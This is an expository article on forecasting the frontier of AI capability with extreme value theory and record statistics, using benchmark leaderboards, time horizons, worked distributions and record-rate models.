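# Forecasting the Frontier of AI Capability with Extreme Value and Record Statistics

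## What the capability frontier is and how it is usually forecast

The capability frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) is the best performance that any AI system has reached on a given measure up to a given date. Governments, AI companies and safety researchers try to forecast where it will be in a year or two, partly because a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network unaided, will probably appear in the best system before it appears in ordinary ones. The frontier is a maximum, and each advance is a record. Statistics has a theory of maxima, called extreme value theory, and a theory of records. Researchers developed both using long series of measurements from floods, sport and climate. AI forecasters have mostly used a simpler method, fitting a trend line to past results and extending it. It is not yet known whether these theories would predict frontier capabilities,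 and the dates at which dangerous ones arrive, any better than trend lines do.

### Benchmarks, scores and records

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a system's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. OSWorld, for example, tests systems on real computer tasks across several operating systems. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, accuracy on OSWorld rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by score, and the top result is called the state of the art (SOTA).

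A worse result changes nothing at the top of a leaderboard, and a better one replaces what was there. The state of the art can therefore stay level or rise, but it cannot fall. Statisticians call such a series a running maximum. Suppose that ten systems come out one after another and take the same test, with these invented scores:

| Release | Score (%) | Mean so far | Running maximum | Record? |
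|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31.0 | 31 | yes |
| 2 | 28 | 29.5 | 31 | |
| 3 | 40 | 33.0 | 40 | yes |
| 4 | 35 | 33.5 | 40 | |
| 5 | 38 | 34.4 | 40 | |
| 6 | 52 | 37.3 | 52 | yes |
| 7 | 44 | 38.3 | 52 | |
| 8 | 49 | 39.6 | 52 | |
| 9 | 47 | 40.4 | 52 | |
| 10 | 61 | 42.5 | 61 | yes |

The first result counts as a record by convention. From the seventh release to the ninth, the mean rises slightly while the running maximum stays the same. The tenth release then raises the mean by about two points and the maximum by nine. If the same ten systems had come out in the opposite order, the final mean would still be 42.5 and the final maximum 61, but the first result would be the only record. Unlike the final mean and maximum, the number and timing of records depend on the order of the scores.

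Real frontiers are harder to measure than this one. A leaderboard includes only results that someone has measured and published, so it gives a lower bound on what the best existing system can do. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models, because it skips some releases and one evaluation typically takes at least a week or two. It is also unclear what counts as one entry in the series, because the frontier can advance without a new model. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network run as a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint (saved state) of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 and also solved a second simulation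 that no model had solved before, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Average, maximum, quantile or record process

A forecast of AI capability depends on whether it is fitted to every system's score or only to the records. A straight line through all ten invented scores reaches about 71 by the fifteenth release, while a line through only the four records reaches about 79. Both forecasts are reasonable, because the first describes a typical future system and the second describes the best one.

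There is a good case for tracking the best model, rather than the average, when the question is about risk. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) does this, unlike earlier forecasts of average performance, because the best available model determines what people can automate at a given time and is the most likely source of new risks. For example, AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts around 20 hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and that the next best model completed 16 steps on average. An average over all the models tested would have risen only a little that month, even though there was now a system that could take over the whole simulated network, and one such system is enough to create the risk.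 Mythos Preview's own average of 22 steps also obscures the danger, which lay in its best three attempts.

A weakness of the maximum is that it depends heavily on luck and on how many people try. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Among the models that developers had built on one small open model, Llama-3.2-1B, the best scored 0.83 on a reasoning benchmark and the second best scored 0.36. The top model's name contained "Benchmaxx", slang for tuning a model to its tests. Zhang and colleagues did not establish what caused the score, but they did not want one such entry to determine their estimate of the capability achievable with a given amount of computing power.

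They estimate a high quantile instead. A quantile is a level that a stated share of results does not exceed, so 98% of results lie at or below the 98th percentile. (In the invented series, 49 would serve as the 80th percentile, since two systems in ten scored higher.) If a laboratory trains twice as many models of the same quality, the expected maximum rises, but the 98th percentile of the underlying distribution does not change. A quantile forecast is also easy to check, because about 2% of later models should land above the line. It suits someone who has a budget and wants to know what a competent team can reliably achieve with it. It is less suitable for a safety forecaster, because a 98th percentile is designed to be insensitive to rare extreme results, which include both flukes and the one system that can really do something new.

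The remaining option is to model how new records occur. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, divide the problem into when the next record will come and how large the improvement will be. (Speedrunning is finishing a video game as fast as possible.) For the invented series, this kind of forecast would give the probability that the eleventh system beats 61 and a range of likely margins. A trend line through the records gives 66 for the eleventh system, whether or not any system has beaten 61.

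### The usual method already follows the best systems

Most current forecasts of the AI frontier already fit their trend lines to record-setting models rather than typical ones. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the default data for its own trend analyses and METR's as "SOTA on release", which includes only models that did strictly better than every earlier release. These models are records in the statistical sense. METR used the same filter in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and Pimpale and colleagues keep a model only if no earlier one scored higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks onto one scale of capability and likewise extends a line through the models that were the best at their release.

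*BRIDGE* (2026), which uses models' performance to estimate how long tasks take people, follows a slightly different rule. It keeps the best model from each two-month window. The best model in one window can be worse than the best from an earlier window, so these points are not always records. They resemble the yearly flood peaks that hydrologists analyze with extreme value theory, although BRIDGE still forecasts with a trend line.

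Nearly everyone in this field looks at the top of the distribution. The main disagreement is whether to fit a trend line through the records or use a probability model of how records arise. A trend line treats the records as points scattered around a smooth curve. It ignores the systems that set no record, six of the ten in the table, whether they missed by one point or by thirty. A probability model can use those near misses, along with the number of attempts and the waits between records. Such details matter in Epoch AI's analysis, for example. Plotting the running maximum day by day can make more frequent releases look like faster progress, purely because of how the plot is constructed, so Epoch AI also ran its analysis on a version that climbs gradually from each record to the next.

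That analysis reached the same broad conclusions whichever way Epoch AI prepared the data, which counts in favour of the simple method. A trend line also needs only a few data points, whereas a probability model needs assumptions about the whole population of systems, including weak, unpublished ones. It could easily do worse than a trend line if those assumptions are wrong.

### The statistical terms, with examples

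The most important of those assumptions is that results are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Rolls of one die are i.i.d. because no roll affects another and the die stays the same. The classical limit theorems about maxima assume i.i.d. draws. AI results fit this assumption poorly, because developers build new models on old ones and learn from one another's successes. Erdil and Sevilla make a narrower assumption, that the size of improvements follows a curve and only the random errors around that curve are i.i.d.

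When the distribution itself changes over time, statisticians call it non-stationary. A mild form is drift, in which the whole distribution shifts steadily. To look for drift, Zhang and colleagues fitted their 98th-percentile line, as a function of the computing power used in training, to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, too many newer models were above the line, a sign that the same computing power was producing better results than before. Change can also be abrupt. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, brought a one-off jump on three of four measures and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models.

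Scores between 0 and 100% raise a different problem, since a straight line through them eventually passes 100%. Many analysts therefore use the logit, log(p/(1−p)), which stretches the scale near both ends. A rise from 50% to 60% is worth 0.41 on the logit scale and a rise from 89% to 99% is worth 2.5. That matches the intuition that cutting errors from eleven in a hundred to one is the larger feat. The model behind Ho and colleagues' common scale has the same form. They assume that

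score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

with C for the capability of the AI model, D for the difficulty of the benchmark and α for how sharply scores respond to the gap between them. Taking logits of both sides leaves logit(score) = α(C − D). Capability that grows steadily then gives a straight line in logits and an S-shaped curve in raw scores. The price is that noise grows near the top. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer adds 0.04 to the logit at 50% and 0.7 at 98%, so a single faulty question can look like real progress.

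Another way around the 100% limit is to measure capability in units of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR hires professionals to do the tasks and times them, fits a curve for each AI agent that relates its chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. That is how long such tasks take humans, not how long GPT-5 works. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

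The time horizons of frontier AI systems have grown roughly exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR) estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Some doublings represent more progress than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

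Researchers usually compare forecasting methods with a backtest, in which they fit each method to older data and score its predictions on newer data. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points on frontier models. Using an intermediate measure of general capability reduced the error to about 8 points. Few of the 38 models were on the frontier when they came out, so these figures are rough, and the same shortage of frontier models will hamper any backtest of a more elaborate theory.

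### Moving distributions and test ceilings

Every method faces two difficulties. One is that the distribution of results keeps moving. Ho and colleagues found that their own trend line, if fitted in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date because it was close to the worst possible time to make a forecast, but a forecaster at the time could not have known that.

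The other difficulty is that tests have ceilings. Once systems score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish the better ones. This is called saturation, and leading benchmarks often reach it within two years of release, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but the supply of long tasks runs out. In May 2026 METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the tasks it then had, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. Changing the test allows measurement to continue, but the new results may not be comparable with the old ones. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting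 Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a dated forecast is therefore always a claim about a particular version of a measuring system.

Both difficulties can occur at once. The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed far above the earlier trend in AISI's tests and saturated the test environment. The earlier trend no longer fit, and the tests could measure too little beyond these results to establish a new one.

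## How the best of many draws behaves

Suppose that n systems take the same test and that their scores are i.i.d. draws from one distribution. Write F(x) for the probability that a single score is x or lower. The best score is x or lower only if every score is, and because the draws are independent the n probabilities multiply:

P(max ≤ x) = F(x)^n

If 90% of systems score 60 or lower, the probability that ten systems all do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For thirty systems, it is 4%. The formula is exact for any n, but it magnifies small errors in F. If the true share is 95%, the probability for thirty systems is 21% rather than 4%, and it is hard to distinguish 90% from 95% with only a few dozen scores.

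### The limit theorem and its three cases

Extreme value theory makes it possible to proceed without knowing all of F. By the central limit theorem, averages of many draws end up close to a normal distribution for almost any F. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the counterpart for maxima. Take the maximum of n i.i.d. draws, subtract a number a_n and divide by a positive number b_n, both of which may change with n. If the distribution of the result converges as n grows, and the limit is not a single fixed value, then the limit must be a generalised extreme value distribution. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *How long should a block be?*, give it as

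G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)) for ξ ≠ 0, wherever the square bracket is positive,

G(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)) for ξ = 0.

Here μ is the location, σ is the scale (the spread) and ξ is the shape parameter, which describes the upper tail.

The theorem does not guarantee convergence. Convergence fails, for example, on a test with 100 questions. If a perfect score has any chance at all, the best of enough draws is 100, a single fixed value. The generalised extreme value distribution may still be a good approximation while scores are far from the ceiling.

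When ξ is above 0, the tail is heavy and the limit is a Fréchet distribution. For example, a quantity that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of 1 or more, has ξ = 0.5. When ξ is 0, the limit is a Gumbel distribution, as it is for draws from a normal or exponential distribution. When ξ is below 0, the draws have a finite upper bound and the limit is a Weibull distribution. Random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, have ξ = −1.

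A ceiling does not always mean a negative ξ. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) points out that a distribution that thins out fast enough near its upper limit still leads to the Gumbel case. For example, a test score whose logit is normally distributed can never pass 100%, but its ξ is 0.

It is hard to know which case applies, because that depends on the tail of the distribution, where data are scarcest. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introduction to the theorem for forecasters, gives the example of human height, which follows a normal distribution only within two or three standard deviations of the mean. A forecaster who assumes normality throughout will therefore underestimate how tall the tallest people are.

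### How the maximum grows with the number of draws

The best of n draws is roughly the level x that one draw in n exceeds on average, so n × P(X > x) = 1. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, P(X > x) is e^(−x), so x = ln n. For a heavy tail, P(X > x) is x^(−1/ξ), so x = n^ξ. For a normal distribution, the tail shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), so x is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. This normal approximation is too high at realistic values of n (at n = 100 it gives 3.03, while the true average is 2.51), so the table gives the exact expected maximum.

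| Draws | Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Exponential (multiples of the mean) | Heavy tail, ξ = 0.5 (multiples of the lowest value) | Uniform from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 5.7 | 0.909 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.99 | 9.7 | 0.968 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 4.68 | 13.8 | 0.984 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 17.7 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.49 | 56.1 | 0.999 |

With normal scores, doubling the entrants from 30 to 60 raises the best score by only about 0.28 standard deviations. With exponential scores it raises the best score by about 0.69 times the mean, and with the heavy tail it multiplies the best score by 1.4. As the number of entrants grows, the normal maximum also becomes more predictable, while the heavy-tailed maximum becomes both larger and more spread out.

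Growth in the number of entrants can nevertheless look like progress. The generalised extreme value distribution is max-stable, meaning that the maximum of m draws from it follows the same kind of distribution, with the same ξ but a new location and scale. In the Gumbel case, the scale stays at σ and the location rises by σ ln m. If the number of entrants doubles every year, the location therefore rises by a constant 0.69σ a year, even though no system is drawn from a better distribution than before. Zhang and colleagues, who fit a high quantile instead of the maximum, add that the maximum also depends on how hard developers searched for good settings and how readily they discarded weak runs.

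### Peaks over a threshold

To fit the generalised extreme value distribution, analysts usually split a long series into blocks, such as years, and keep the largest value in each. This discards a lot. The second-best result in a strong year may beat the best of a weak one. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every value above a high threshold u instead, including the near misses. Its basis is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. Under essentially the same conditions as before, the amount by which a value exceeds u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution once u is high enough:

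P(X − u ≤ y, given X > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξy/σ_u)^(−1/ξ)

For ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes 1 − exp(−y/σ_u). The shape parameter ξ is the same as for the maximum, and the scale σ_u depends on the threshold.

In an invented example, 20 of 400 models score above 70 on an open-ended scale, and σ_u is 5. The chance that a new model exceeds 85 is the 5% chance of passing 70 multiplied by the chance that a model above 70 also exceeds 85. The result is about one in 400 if ξ = 0, one in 210 if ξ = 0.2, and one in 1,950 if ξ = −0.2. Twenty exceedances are too few to tell these cases apart. In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) treat about 20 as the minimum for fitting the distribution at all. The large-sample standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k for k exceedances, which is 0.22 at k = 20 and ξ = 0, larger than the 0.2 gap between neighbouring cases.

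Lowering the threshold brings in more data, but also values that are not extreme, for which the theorem's approximation may be poor. This is a problem even for normally distributed data, whose ξ approaches its limit of 0 so slowly that fits to real samples give a negative value. For a threshold two standard deviations above the mean, the best local approximation has ξ near −0.16, which implies an endpoint at about 4.7 standard deviations, although the normal distribution has no endpoint. The error matters little in a forecast for the next thousand draws, but it would be serious in a claim about what values are possible.

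Block length involves a similar choice. Belzile and Davison fitted winter wind gusts at a Californian weather station, where the highest gust on record was 92 miles per hour. One-day blocks implied gusts far above that within 50 years, while longer blocks roughly agreed on more moderate values. They also calculated that keeping only the best of twelve draws makes the confidence interval for the scale about eight times as long, but the interval for the level that one draw in twenty exceeds only about 25% to 45% longer. This gives some support to AI forecasters who use only the best models, since they want to predict high levels. *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (2018) concludes that "there is no winner" in the general choice between blocks and thresholds.

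### Estimating an upper limit

If ξ is negative, the generalised Pareto distribution has an upper endpoint at u − σ_u/ξ, which an analyst can estimate by fitting σ_u and ξ to the exceedances. In the example above, ξ = −0.2 gives an endpoint of 70 + 5/0.2 = 95. The estimate is sensitive to ξ because the formula divides by it. With the same u and σ_u, changing ξ to −0.1 moves the endpoint to 120, and if ξ is 0 or more, there is no endpoint.

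Statisticians have tested the method most thoroughly on human lifespans. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) combined records from several countries and estimated the endpoint using deaths above three age thresholds. With deaths above age 105, the estimate was about 135 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 131 to 143. Above 108, it was 147, with an interval from 133 to beyond 180. Above 110, the estimate exceeded 180 years, if it was finite at all, and the interval had no apparent upper end. The first interval is the narrowest but probably the least trustworthy. The risk of death is still rising at 105 and levels off by about 109, so including deaths at the younger ages produces a limit that the oldest people's records do not support.

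The same objection applies to *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan* (2026), which found a negative ξ, and so a finite limit, at every age threshold from 98 to 102 in Belgian and Dutch data. Its estimates of ξ also rose with the threshold, but the confidence intervals widened too much for the trend to be conclusive.

Uncertainty about an endpoint is lopsided, because the endpoint cannot be below the highest value already seen but may be far above it. *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023) gives an example in which the best estimate is around 128 years and the upper bound is so high that it excludes almost nothing. It warns that symmetric confidence intervals are likely to be very misleading. Even when an analysis finds no endpoint, enormous records may still be unlikely. According to Belzile and colleagues, a person's chance of surviving each further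 year after 109 is about one half. That sets no upper limit on age, but a person aged 110 has only about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 130.

### When the distribution moves

The methods so far assume that F stays the same. To relax this, statisticians let the parameters of the generalised extreme value distribution change, most simply by giving the location a trend:

μ(t) = μ0 + μ1·t

Models whose parameters change over time usually hold ξ constant. According to *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (2025), modeling changes in ξ over time is unrealistic because ξ is already hard to estimate when nothing changes. The location can also depend on another measured quantity, called a covariate, instead of the date. In *Non-stationarity in Esbjerg sea-level returnlevels* (2019), the best model for yearly extremes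 at a Danish port had a location of 195 + 1.4 × mean sea level (in centimetres), a scale of 41 and a ξ of 0. A 50-centimetre rise in mean sea level therefore raises the location by 70 centimetres, and a level that had a 1% chance of being exceeded each year before the rise has a chance of about 5% after it.

The extreme value model cannot predict the rise itself. That has to come from elsewhere, in this case from climate science. In the Gumbel case the expected maximum at time t is

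μ0 + μ1·t + 0.58σ.

Only the middle term changes, and it is an ordinary trend line. The extreme value part adds a constant and describes the scatter, which is lopsided towards high values. It helps turn a forecast into the probability of passing some level, but it doesn't show whether the line will stay straight.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier of AI capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on their common scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67, while the ten best models all lay within about 0.2 units of one another. Over two years the trend adds 1.1 units, and the uncertainty about its slope alone spans 0.44 units, more than twice the gap between the first model and the tenth. Modeling the scatter among models more carefully would therefore improve such a forecast very little.

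Forecasters must also choose the form of the trend. *A novel statistical workflow for nonstationary modelling of successive Fréchet extremes* (2025) works through both linear and exponential changes in location. Suppose a location of 10 rises to 12 in its first year. After five years, a linear trend reaches 20 and an exponential one reaches about 25, a difference that could easily exceed the scatter. *Evidence for increasing frequency of extreme coastal sea levels* (2020) considered eight model structures for each of four covariates, and had long tide records to help choose among them. AI forecasters have only a few years of data and at least as many plausible covariates, including computing power, spending and the date.

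### Do AI models behave like independent draws?

The number of draws is small. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited 243 models from 42 providers on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. That is a large collection for this field, but if the top tenth counts as the tail, the tail contains only 24 models, barely above the minimum of 20. The models also appeared over more than a year, during which the whole distribution shifted.

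The models are also far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and, on a second leaderboard, for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models agreed more even after accounting for shared company and architecture, which makes it harder to treat the frontier as a set of separate attempts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as causes.

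These are correlations between errors on individual questions. A maximum depends on whether whole scores rise and fall together, for which they are only indirect evidence. A simple model shows what would follow if scores did. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents equally correlated errors in this way, and the same form can describe scores:

Z_j = √ρ·U + √(1 − ρ)·ε_j

U is the luck that all the models share, ε_j is model j's own luck, both are standard normal, and ρ is the correlation between any two models. The shared luck moves every model equally, so it doesn't change the gaps between them. The expected maximum is therefore √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent draws. With 30 models and ρ = 0.5, it falls from 2.04 to 1.44 standard deviations, about the same as for 8 independent models. With ρ = 0.8, it falls to the level expected from between 3 and 4 independent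 models. The maximum also becomes harder to predict, because adding models does not average out the shared luck. At ρ = 0.5, its standard deviation rises from about 0.50 to 0.79.

The effective number of draws depends on what it is used for. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found only 2.5 to 3.6 effective independent voters among 17 vision-language models, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the effective number of AI judges has a ceiling if their errors stay positively correlated. Both results concern votes. For an average of n draws with equal pairwise correlation ρ, the effective number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is about 2 for 30 models at ρ = 0.5, compared with 8 for the maximum. The effective number for the maximum has no such ceiling, because part of each new model's result is independent of the others.

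If each model's result resembles only the few before it, the limit theorem still holds, but with fewer effective draws. Majumdar and colleagues divide n by the correlation length, so 60 models that come in runs of three similar ones count as about 20. Similarly, Belzile and Davison use an extremal index θ between 0 and 1, so m draws count as mθ, and the shape parameter ξ does not change.

AI developers, however, often build each model on the one before and keep what worked. Kim and colleagues found 97% agreement on errors between one of Meta's vision models and a related text-only model. When gains and losses carry over without fading, the series resembles a random walk, in which every value equals the previous one plus a random step. No general theory of maxima covers such strong dependence, but the random walk has an exact solution. After n steps, its expected maximum is roughly 0.8√n times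 the typical step, far above the √(2 ln n) of independent normal draws. Shared luck lowers the best of a group released together, but inheritance, which is probably more important for AI, makes the maximum climb faster over time.

Selective publication hides the number of draws. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4, and found that some providers could test many versions and publish only the best. If 27 versions were equally good and their measured scores were independent normal draws, the best score would lie about 2 standard deviations above the average. A score selected this way is the maximum of several draws, so it follows a different distribution from the score of a laboratory that submitted only one model.

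Lifespan researchers face a similar problem. Belzile and colleagues reject one well-known list of very old people for statistical work because it has no defined rule for inclusion and record holders are more likely to appear on it. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every submitted score, including those of private variants. These records would also give extreme value analysts the near misses and the true number of attempts, which they now lack.

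## How often records fall, with and without underlying improvement

A record can fall because systems have improved or because more people have tried. Extreme value theory describes how high the best of many results will be, which depends on the tail of the distribution. Record theory describes when the best result changes. Its basic theorems hold for any continuous distribution, so a forecaster can use them without estimating ξ. They give the number of records to expect when nothing is improving, which is the natural baseline for judging claims of improvement.

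### Records when nothing improves

Suppose that results are i.i.d. draws from a continuous distribution, so that no two are ever equal. Each of the first n results is equally likely to be the largest, so the nth is a record with probability 1/n. The second draw is a record half the time and the hundredth is a record one time in a hundred. Adding up the chances gives the expected number of records:

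1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

Without underlying improvement, the expected number of records is about 5.2 in 100 draws and 7.5 in 1,000. These are also the expected maxima of 100 and 1,000 exponential draws with mean 1. Draw k beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/k, and when an exponential draw beats the previous maximum, it does so by 1 on average. Draw k therefore adds 1/k to both the expected number of records and the expected maximum.

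A record at one draw does not change the chance of a record at a later one, as Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, shows. The variance of the number of records is therefore the sum of 1/k − 1/k² over all the draws, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 for ten draws and 1.9 for 100. The ten invented scores in the first section, which rose from 31 to 61, contained four records. That looks like steady progress, but ten draws from an unchanging distribution produce four or more records 29% of the time. (Real benchmark scores are rounded, so ties occur, and the i.i.d. number of strict records is then slightly lower.)

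The waits between records get longer. If the latest record came at draw N, the chance that it still stands k draws later is N/(N + k). A record from draw 50 has an even chance of lasting to draw 100 and a one-in-ten chance of lasting to draw 500. This probability shrinks so slowly that the average wait for the next record is infinite. The timing of the previous record is easier to estimate, because on average it came about halfway between the start and the latest one. Krug concludes that records "can be predicted only with hindsight".

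Erdil and Sevilla prove in an appendix that successive record times grow by a factor approaching e, about 2.72, per record. Their intuition is that a record in the top 10% of the distribution takes about ten draws to beat. The new record lands somewhere in that top 10%, on average in the top 5%, and then takes about 20 draws to beat, which is a factor of 2. The factor is e instead because growth compounds, so the relevant average is the geometric one, and the geometric average of a fraction spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1/e. Individual ratios still vary enormously, however long the series.

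Long plateaus are normal in such a series. Majumdar and Ziff (2008), in *Universal Record Statistics of Random Walks and Lévy Flights*, report that the longest-lasting record stands, on average, for about 62% of the length of a long i.i.d. series and about 63% of the length of a long random walk. A top score that has stood for most of a leaderboard's history is therefore weak evidence about which process generated the scores.

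### Why real records fall more often

Few real series behave like i.i.d. draws. *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) collected 171 series with 5,278 records from sport, games, biology and technology. The i.i.d. model matched almost none of the series, and in many of them records arrived faster as time went on. Record theorists have explained the extra records by relaxing the i.i.d. assumptions one at a time.

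The simplest change keeps the distribution fixed and lets the number of attempts grow. Krug attributes this model to Yang, who devised it to explain Olympic records, and to Nevzorov, who developed it further. Suppose that N_t attempts arrive in period t. The best attempt so far is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it belongs to the latest period is

N_t / (N_1 + N_2 + … + N_t).

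If the number of attempts multiplies by g each period, the latest period always holds roughly the same share of all attempts, and the chance of a record tends to 1 − 1/g. If attempts double every year, a new record is set in half of all years, indefinitely, even if the typical attempt never improves. Slower growth produces fewer records. Yang estimated that the pool of athletes grew by a factor of about 1.08 between one Olympics and the next, which implies a new record in a given event at only about 7% of Games. He concluded that population growth could not explain how often Olympic records fell.

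That result led Ballerini and Resnick to study the opposite case, in which the number of attempts stays fixed and the athletes improve. In this linear drift model, the result at time k is Y_k + ck, where the Y_k are i.i.d. and c is the drift per period. The record rate now tends to a positive constant as long as the Y_k have a finite mean. The constant is usually hard to calculate, but there is an exact answer when the Y_k follow a Gumbel distribution with scale β. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, give the chance of a record in period n, which in this notation is

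(1 − e^(−c/β)) / (1 − e^(−nc/β)).

As n grows, the chance of a new record in period n approaches 1 − e^(−c/β). If the drift c is a tenth of β, this limit is 9.5%. By the fiftieth period the chance is almost at that limit, while without drift it would have fallen to 2%.

Drift has the most effect when results have a hard upper limit and the least when the tail is heavy. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the whole distribution moves up by 0.001 per draw. The chance of a record at the fiftieth draw then rises from 2% to about 4%. With a heavy tail (ξ = 0.5, lowest value 1), the same drift raises the chance only to 2.02%, because records depend on rare, huge values that a small shift hardly affects. If ξ is above 1, the mean is infinite and the record rate falls towards zero whatever the drift.

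A third process is the random walk, in which each result builds on the last. Majumdar and Ziff showed that the expected number of records after n steps is about 2√(n/π) for any continuous, symmetric distribution of steps, including very heavy-tailed ones. A record's chance of surviving doesn't depend on how many steps came before it. A new record has about a 6% chance of lasting another 100 steps, while an i.i.d. record set at draw 100 has a 50% chance of lasting another 100 draws. The number of records also varies far more between random walks than between i.i.d. series. In 100 steps of a walk, the mean is 11.3 and the standard deviation is 7.9.

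The table gives the expected number of records for each process. For growing attempts, this is the expected number of periods whose best result beats all earlier ones.

| Process | 10 periods | 100 periods | 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distribution, constant attempts | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Attempts growing by 10.5% per period | 3.3 | 12.3 | 97.9 |
| Gumbel results with a drift of 0.1β per period | 3.3 | 12.3 | 97.9 |
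| Random walk | 3.5 | 11.3 | 35.7 |

After ten periods, all four processes are within about half a standard deviation of each other, so a series that short is not enough to tell them apart. After 100 periods, the fixed distribution is well behind the others, but a random walk still looks much like a drift. The rows for growing attempts and drift match at every length.

### Drift and growing attempts can look identical

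The two rows agree because the formulas are the same. In the growing-attempts model, the exact chance of a record in period n is (1 − 1/g)/(1 − g^(−n)). Setting g = e^(c/β) turns this into the formula for Gumbel drift.

This follows from the max-stability of the Gumbel distribution. If the number of attempts grows by a factor of g each year, the distribution of the yearly best shifts up by β ln g a year and otherwise stays the same. This is the linear drift model with c = β ln g. Both models give the same probabilities for the dates and sizes of records and for the yearly bests that set no record, so no analysis of those figures, however long the series, can show whether systems improved or developers made more attempts.

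The difference matters for forecasting because the number of attempts can stop growing. Suppose that attempts have doubled every year for ten years, starting from one, giving 512 in the tenth year and 1,023 in all. The chance of a record has settled at about one half. If the number then stays at 512 a year, the chance falls to 33% the next year, 25% the year after and 8% ten years after the growth stopped. If a drift of 0.69β a year had produced the same history, the chance would stay at one half. A forecaster who expects spending on AI to level off therefore needs to know whether past records came from growth in attempts or from drift.

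Berdahl and colleagues looked for signs that the number of attempts was growing by examining the waits between records, which should follow an exponential distribution in Yang's model. They could not reject that distribution for about two-thirds of their series. But the fitted waits implied that attempts grew by at most 0.8%, and they took this as a sign that another factor was also involved. Their test could not have identified growth in attempts, because a Gumbel distribution with drift produces the same distribution of waits.

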